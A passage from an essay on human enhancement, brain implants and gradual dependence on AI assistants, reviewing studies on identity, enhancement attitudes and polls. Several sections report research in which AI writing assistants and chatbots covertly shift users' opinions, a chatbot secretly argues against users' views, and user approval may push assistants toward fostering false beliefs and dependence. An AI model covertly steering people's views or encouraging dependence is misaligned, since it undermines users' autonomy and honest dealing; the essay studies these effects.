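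Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, was not satisfied, partly because the American survey used a different personality questionnaire. He also wanted researchers to record people's predictions and then follow the same people to see how much they changed. His more damaging criticism is that people can look mistaken even if they foresaw everything they could have. Suppose a woman is sure that in ten years security will matter either two points more to her or two points less, and thinks both equally likely. Her best single prediction is no change, but after ten years she will report a change of two points, so the comparison will count her as wrong.

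The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a similar point about a study in which people said whether their best friend and their favourite food, music, holiday and hobby would be the same in ten years. As Berreby explains, someone can expect to change and still correctly answer "the same" to every question. If each of the five has a 30 per cent chance of changing, "the same" is the best answer each time, yet the chance that at least one will change is 83 per cent.

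Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". People could answer without guessing the direction of the change, and the gap was still there. But neither that question nor the comparison with the American survey was about values, so the gap for values, the largest they found, has the least support.

They suggest two causes. People like to think well of themselves and may not want to believe that their admirable values will be replaced. People may also find change hard to imagine and conclude that it is unlikely. The second mistake would be dangerous for someone volunteering for merger. Tubig and Klein's interviewees at least noticed that they could not picture themselves enhanced. Someone who didn't notice this might picture her present self with a better memory and assume that nothing else would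 change.

If the illusion is real, a volunteer should probably raise her estimate of how much her values will change, but she can't tell from the study by how much. The study measured change over ten years of ordinary life, during which people marry, change jobs and grow up, and much of that change may be for the better. It did not measure how often values become corrupted. It also doesn't conflict with the evidence that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes fairly well, because a person can correctly predict that she will be happy while misjudging what will make her happy.

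The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that researchers can rarely produce transformative experiences on demand and may have to follow people over long periods to capture lasting changes. They could do this in implant trials. Before surgery, each participant and a close friend could rate the participant's values and predict what the ratings would be in five years. Repeating the ratings then would show how accurate the predictions were, though somebody would still have to judge whether an unpredicted change was a loss.

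### Which traits people think make them who they are

People consider some changes to the mind more serious than others. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. In different versions, he recovers completely, can no longer recognise objects, forgets his past, loses his desires or loses his conscience. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim.

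| What Jim loses | Average disagreement that he is still Jim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Recognition of objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his life | 3.7 |
| Desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of his conscience took the average past the neutral midpoint of 4.

A second experiment is closer to enhancement. Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 people to imagine pills that each permanently remove one trait and nothing else, and to rate how much each pill would change a person, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, personality traits 52, and desires, memories and perception about 40 each. Losing empathy scored 64, losing knowledge of mathematics 45 and forgetting how to ride a bicycle 20.

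The pills that removed bad traits scored just as high. Participants thought curing a psychopath would change him by 74 per cent, more than losing empathy would change anyone else. So they were judging how deep a change went, not whether it was harmful. By this measure, the moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu want would change people more than the cognitive enhancement they worry about.

The pattern held in other settings. When 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation, they picked honesty in 89 per cent of the pairs that included it and intelligence in 38 per cent. Another 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years apart, and thought that becoming cruel would change his true self about twice as much as becoming good at multitasking. These were small online samples of Americans, but *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's database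 of repeated experiments, lists a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025.

Participants who denied that the patient was still Jim may have meant that he had died and somebody else had his body, or only that his friends would hardly know him. Urminsky and Bartels think that people who give such answers are judging how much of what defines a person has lasted, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict on survival or simply counting similarities. That resembles Parfit's idea that survival comes in degrees, but it describes only what people believe. If the bodily account of identity is correct, a volunteer with an intact conscience and a copied brain is dead even if most people would say the volunteer had survived.

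*How personal theories of the self shape beliefs about identity continuity*, by Molouki, Chen and colleagues, argues that people's ideas of who they are include a theory of how they will develop. According to the version of the chapter published in 2020, *How Personal Theories of the Self Shape Beliefs about Personal Continuity*, people find a change more disruptive if it is unwelcome, if it departs from the path they expected to follow, or if it affects a trait that they think shapes many of their others.

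Gradual enhancement could feel safer than it is, because whether someone feels like the same person after a change depends on what she expected. If a company tells a customer to expect each upgrade and describes it as the next stage of her growth, she may feel like the same person however much her values have changed. The company can influence her expectations without making the device any safer.

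*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) connected these beliefs to what people would agree to take. In four studies, healthy young people were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social ease, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), people ranked reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental traits, mathematical ability and concentration a little higher, and empathy and kindness as the most fundamental.

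People would apparently accept sharper minds but refuse to have their kindness altered. This supports the augmentation strategy less than it first seems to, because the pills in these studies had only their stated effects. The citalopram in Crockett's experiments, an antidepressant, also changed how people judged harm. A volunteer who would never take a pill for kindness might willingly take one for concentration that affected her kindness as a side effect.

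The reluctance was also easy to remove. When Riis and colleagues advertised the same drug with slogans that presented it as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred the less fundamental changes. If a slogan can change the preferences of healthy young people in a study, regulators should care how clinics and manufacturers describe a device when they ask for consent.

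Riis and colleagues also found that people who thought an enhancement was morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal, but not more likely to want it themselves. A survey about whether implants should be legal therefore does not show how many people would get one.

### Deciding when part of the answer is missing

Paul assumes that people care a great deal about what a new life would be like. In 2018 the philosophers Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli tested this by asking people how they would decide whether to have a child, become a vampire or live under alien rule. Participants gave no more weight to what the experience would be like than to other considerations, and Reuter and Messerli concluded that it matters less than Paul thinks.

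Zoh, Paul and Crockett (2024) offer another interpretation in *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions*. People tend to give more weight to whatever they can easily judge, which psychologists call the evaluability bias. A customer who knows nothing about diamonds may choose by size because he cannot assess clarity, though he would care about clarity if he could see it. Similarly, people may give little weight to what parenthood is like because they know they cannot find out. Zoh, Paul and Crockett report new experiments that support both this interpretation and the claim that people do care about the experience.

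In an earlier experiment, Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, recruited 100 adults aged 18 to 40 who had no children. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how important six considerations would be in deciding whether to have a child. What parenthood would feel like ranked fourth, as in Reuter and Messerli's study, with an average of 8.0, compared with 9.3 for talking to their partner and 9.0 for the cost.

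Chituc and colleagues then offered the 100 participants an imaginary trip to a possible future, where they would spend 24 hours as a parent and return with vivid memories and no time lost. Of these participants, 76 per cent said they would go, and 91 per cent of those said they would pay. The median price was $150, but a few very large answers, up to $10 million, raised the mean above $137,000. Among people who were unsure but leaned towards having children, 96 per cent said they would go, compared with 47 per cent of those who were certain they did not want any.

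People who were unsure about having children were much keener on the trip than those who had decided. Curiosity about time travel alone wouldn't explain that difference, so there is good reason to think the trip appealed to them as a way of deciding. But they may have wanted to know more than how parenthood feels, since in a day in the future they would also learn what the child costs and whether their partner gets up at night. The planned follow-up, which would offer the trip to parents considering a second child, should help because they already know what parenthood is like.

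The bias may lead someone choosing between two implants to rely on price, battery life or number of electrodes, because she cannot easily compare what each device would lead her to care about. A trial period would help less than the imaginary trip. Travellers presumably return from that trip with their old values, but after a day with a device that changed her values, she might judge the trial by the new ones.

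None of these experiments shows whether a choice made without the missing knowledge is rational. If people badly want to know what parenthood is like, Paul is right about how they would prefer to decide. Dougherty and colleagues can accept that and still say other evidence is good enough to decide on.

### Who says they would have a brain chip

Opinion polls measure willingness directly, and the best use samples that represent a whole country. MIT Technology Review's *Poll on Human Enhancement Shows Divided Public* (2016) reports that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 4,685 adults about gene editing for babies, brain chips and synthetic blood. Responses were mostly negative, and about two-thirds said they would not want a brain chip themselves.

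The wording of survey questions matters. In a question that Tubig and Klein quote, Pew told respondents that doctors were developing implants for people with an illness or disability, and that healthy people might one day use them for "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information in everyday life." People in Riis and colleagues' studies were most relaxed about enhancing those abilities. Pew's question did not include any change in values, or an AI system taking part in the owner's thinking.

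Pew ran another survey on the subject in November 2021, with just over 10,000 adults, and published the results in 2022. This time it described chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent thought it would be a good one, and the rest were unsure. Seventy-eight per cent would not want a chip themselves, and 20 per cent would. But most people favoured implants that helped paralysed patients move. A larger share opposed having a chip than in 2016, but Pew had changed the description, so the two results are not reliable evidence of a trend.

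Even the later survey is now only a baseline, because Pew conducted it a year before ChatGPT's release and more than two years before Neuralink's first human implant. Respondents had little reason to think of a brain chip as protection against AI, and Pew did not ask them to. Someone who would refuse a chip that improved her concentration might accept one if she believed it would help prevent a catastrophe, or she might be even more alarmed by it.

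Being willing to get an implant is also different from choosing one rationally. A poll would count the engineer as willing, even though she accepted an implant because a friend's had gone well and should have refused by her own values. A respondent who said no might have reasoned just as badly. And a majority for or against brain chips, however large, could not show whether merged people would keep their values.

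Pollsters usually ask what people would want without specifying what everyone else would do. Ana and Ben would both have told Pew that they preferred a world where neither merged, but both would still have merged. A poll could ask separately whether people would get an implant if hardly any of their colleagues had one, if half did, and if nearly all did. The answers would show how much of the demand came from fear of falling behind.

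A small minority might be enough to start that process. A fifth of American adults is more than 50 million people. With the values used for Ana and Ben, if a fifth of the population merged, the value for everyone else would drop from 3 to 2.4, and some people who had told Pew they would never want a chip would have a new reason to get one.

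## Gradual dependence on AI systems without a single decision

A brain chip requires an operation, which anyone can refuse, so pollsters can ask people whether they would accept a chip. Some writers argue that people are already merging with machines through chatbots and writing assistants, which require no surgery. If they are right, there is no moment at which anyone could ask for consent to the merger.

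### The claim that merger has begun

Torres wants to stop the merger but agrees with Altman that it has begun. The main example is schoolwork. When Torres asked a class of 350 university students whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. On this view, students who hand over their critical thinking to AI are adding it to their own cognitive systems, so losing the AI might feel like "a serious if reversible form of brain damage". Other people rely on AI for friendship or romance, or give it the tedious parts of their jobs. Each step looks trivial and people soon get used to it, a process Ullmann-Margalit would have called drifting.

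The show of hands is weak evidence of how many students cheated, since most of the people who raised their hands could have had the same notorious student in mind. Torres acknowledges that people have relied on tools since the Stone Age, and the article distinguishes technologies that improve human life from those that would turn people into something else. A chatbot that writes essays could be either kind, depending on what comes next. The examples show that people depend on AI, but they don't by themselves show that people are merging with it.

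In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that AI now takes part in how people direct their attention, reason and decide, so safety researchers should study the person and the AI as one system. They think researchers who treat AI as an outside agent will miss three failures.

- **Loss of skill.** People who let AI weigh evidence for them may get worse at doing it themselves. Writing and calculators also took over mental work, but they left people to judge the results.
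- **Transfer of authority over beliefs.** A search engine lists competing sources, whereas a chatbot gives one fluent answer. Users may feel that they understand the subject while losing the ability to check what they have read.
- **Misalignment that the user does not notice.** Psychologists often call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. "System 0" is the filtering that AI does before a person starts to think, as when a recommendation system chooses which news stories they see.

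Gutoreva and colleagues admit that nobody has directly validated their framework. Their proposed remedy is "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI check each other. The AI would show its sources and how uncertain it is, and prompt users to verify important claims. These features are sensible, but people cannot correct an influence they do not notice, so somebody else would still have to check the AI for the third failure.

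### When a tool is part of a person's mind

The best-known argument for counting a tool as part of a mind comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), a paper by Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark. They compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook that he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. In their view, a process that we would call thinking if it happened inside the head still counts as thinking when part of it happens outside.

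Clark and Chalmers do not count every tool as part of its user's mind. They count Otto's notebook because he always has it with him, can find the information in it easily, and trusts it automatically. They also consider requiring that he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time and wrote it down for that reason, but they are unsure whether this is essential.

An AI assistant on a phone is easy to consult and nearly always available, unless its owner has reached a message limit or stopped paying. Some users trust it automatically. But Otto's notebook contains only what he put in it, while an assistant composes answers that its user has never considered. An assistant that stores a user's own notes is therefore much closer to Otto's notebook than one that tells her how to vote.

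None of these conditions concerns who controls the tool. If an assistant does qualify as part of a customer's mind, a company that replaces the underlying model without asking has altered that mind, as if someone had rewritten Otto's notebook while he slept. If the assistant is more like an adviser, the company has only swapped one adviser for another. Critics of the thesis, notably Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, would prefer the second description because they think something can be closely connected to a person's thinking without being part of it. Either way, the company can change what the customer believes, and her automatic trust in the assistant makes this easier. Gutoreva and colleagues warn against this trust, which also helps the assistant qualify as part of her mind.

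### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, report two further experiments, with 2,582 people, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) gives the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of the tests as they typed, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point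 scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions.

Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. The opinions of those who used the assistant again shifted towards its side, while the control group's did not. Most users denied that it had influenced them. Warning them about the bias before they wrote made no difference, and neither did telling them afterwards. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. This casts doubt on consent forms as a solution, because they would also work by telling people about the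 influence.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) helps explain why people do not notice their growing dependence on AI. In 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, reading and judging the AI assistant's suggestions became a central part of writing and replaced some of the work of finding ideas. Writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but much of what they considered came from the assistant.

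The effect extends beyond political opinions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them the answer of a biased AI. Working with the AI made people's judgements more biased. They changed their answers 33 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent when it agreed.

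### Whether small influences add up

Changes of opinion often fade, but the earlier calculation, in which 69 small upgrades halve a person's commitment, assumes that every change lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's views on British policies more than elite debaters did. This seems to be because the AI wrote more, averaging 294 words a reply to the debaters' 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. When researchers questioned many of the participants again a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

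Suppose someone has one such conversation every ten months, each one moves them by 12.9 points, and the same share of the change always survives. The furthest their opinion could get from its starting point is

12.9 / (1 − 1.9/12.9) = 15.1 points

So the effect of occasional persuasion soon levels off. Daily use would leave much less time for each change to fade.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied frequent use by building a chatbot service and giving 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly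 persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations.

The secret persuasion had little effect, partly because it was rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention. But users whose earlier conversations had suggested the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and their views shifted no more. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. Compared with the control group, users in the persuasion group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

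This is the best evidence that ordinary use does not quickly change people's opinions against their will. But it covers only one policy and eight weeks, and the chatbot's instruction was deliberately restrained. Velez and colleagues also paid the same users to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised social media to some of them. The praise moved their views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. An assistant therefore has more influence on subjects that people bring to it, and many people now bring it their personal problems.

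An opinion about basic income is also not a core value. Someone can change their mind about a policy because they learned more about its effects, and still care just as much about poor people. None of these experiments shows that AI changed what people care about most.

### Losing skills

Gutoreva and colleagues argue that AI can erode skills but do not measure the effect. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured it in a 2025 study of nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower than them in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, which supports the idea that design matters.

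Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI in colonoscopies, where it points out growths that could become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28 per cent of patients before they began using it and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

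Losing a skill does not always matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that people with satellite navigation lose no real power by forgetting how to steer by the stars. The loss does matter if they need the skill to understand their situation or act on their values. One such skill is telling when an AI is wrong, without which a person could not sensibly decide how much more to rely on AI.

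### Dependence in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for this more serious kind of loss in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They searched for cases in which a user might come to believe something false, let Claude make their moral judgements, or hand over personal decisions and actions. AI models classified the conversations so that researchers did not have to read them.

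The most common kind of severe case, the risk of seriously false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked Claude for a verdict on their partner and accepted it. Others sent messages that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limits.

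These figures count conversations, not people. If every conversation carried the same independent risk of 0.076 per cent, the chance that someone would have at least one severe case in 1,000 conversations would be

1 − (1 − 0.00076)^1000 = 53 per cent

The true share is probably much lower, because the same few people likely account for many of the cases. The study could not track users across conversations, so its data cannot show whether this is true.

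The study found no confirmed case in which a user had made a moral judgement that went against their own values. But it could detect one only if the user said so in the same conversation, and people who have gradually adopted an assistant's judgements may see nothing to report. Most users who had come to hold a false belief kept it. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were rated positively more often than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though it is unclear why.

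Companies use ratings like these in training, so customer approval could push assistants steadily in one direction. The evidence is mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard model of human preferences to pick the best of many possible replies, the share of harmful replies changed little.

Using AI can also lead people to prefer it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot with each session and told it more about themselves. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even if they had not chosen the AI the first time. They made the second choice straight after the first conversation, so the effect may be brief. If it lasts, a user's later preference for AI would be poor evidence that relying on it had been a good idea.

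### Sending thoughts to an AI

People still have to type or speak to an assistant, which gives them a moment to decide what to ask. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 to help remove that step at Conduit, a company training AI models to turn brain activity into text, using sensors outside the skull. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), she imagines wearing a headband to work in 2027. Every ten seconds, a model turns her vague reactions into written instructions and sends them to an AI agent. When she finds some chart labels confusing, the agent has the charts relabelled. While she makes coffee, she briefly thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate, and the agent starts preparing material for it.

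In her forecast, AI systems receive the encoded thoughts without any text by 2030, and going without the headband is annoying. The company has also begun work on sending signals into the brain. By 2035 the AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb", and she thinks faster than ever even with it turned off.

Bashkansky calls these scenes optimistic but highly plausible, and has an obvious interest in Conduit's success. Her evidence is that the model's predictions improve linearly with the logarithm of the hours of brain data. If going from 100 to 1,000 hours brings a certain improvement, the next equal improvement requires 10,000 hours. Progress could continue for a long time, but it would become steadily more expensive.

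The system she describes would also weaken consent to individual actions. The sensors pick up only part of a thought, and the model fills in the rest with what the user would probably say. The resulting instruction could therefore differ from what the user wanted, and there would be no typed request to check it against. The system could also act on passing thoughts that the user would never choose to act on. It could ask the user to confirm each instruction, but it would then lose much of its speed. An obvious time to ask for consent again would be when the headband starts sending signals into the brain, but by then customers might have relied on it for years and find it hard to refuse.

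### How far the comparison with implants holds

Everyday AI use resembles having an implant that is regularly upgraded. A company can change the system after people have come to rely on it, and can influence their opinions without their noticing. Nobody asks them to approve the changes as a whole. Users who dread reaching their message limits are also a little like Rita Leggett, who would have done anything to keep her seizure-warning device.

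But a user can close a chatbot, try a competitor's or ask a friend, all without surgery. The chatbot affects her only through what she reads and hears, not by redesigning her brain or sending current through it. That also makes it easier to inspect. Velez and colleagues point out that auditors could send a chatbot the same questions over time and see whether its answers become more political. Researchers can also randomly assign people to use an assistant or go without, which they cannot yet do with a large enhancement.

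The freedom to stop using AI is less useful when schools and employers expect everyone to use it, because anyone who stops alone falls behind, as Ana would if only Ben merged. A student who has never learned to write an argument without AI also has no earlier skill to go back to, much like a child who received an implant in infancy.

Users can still make an important decision both with and without an AI assistant, which would be difficult or dangerous for many people with implants. They only have to write down what they think before they ask the assistant and compare it with what they think afterwards. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues made this comparison for their participants and found a change of mind that most participants would have denied.
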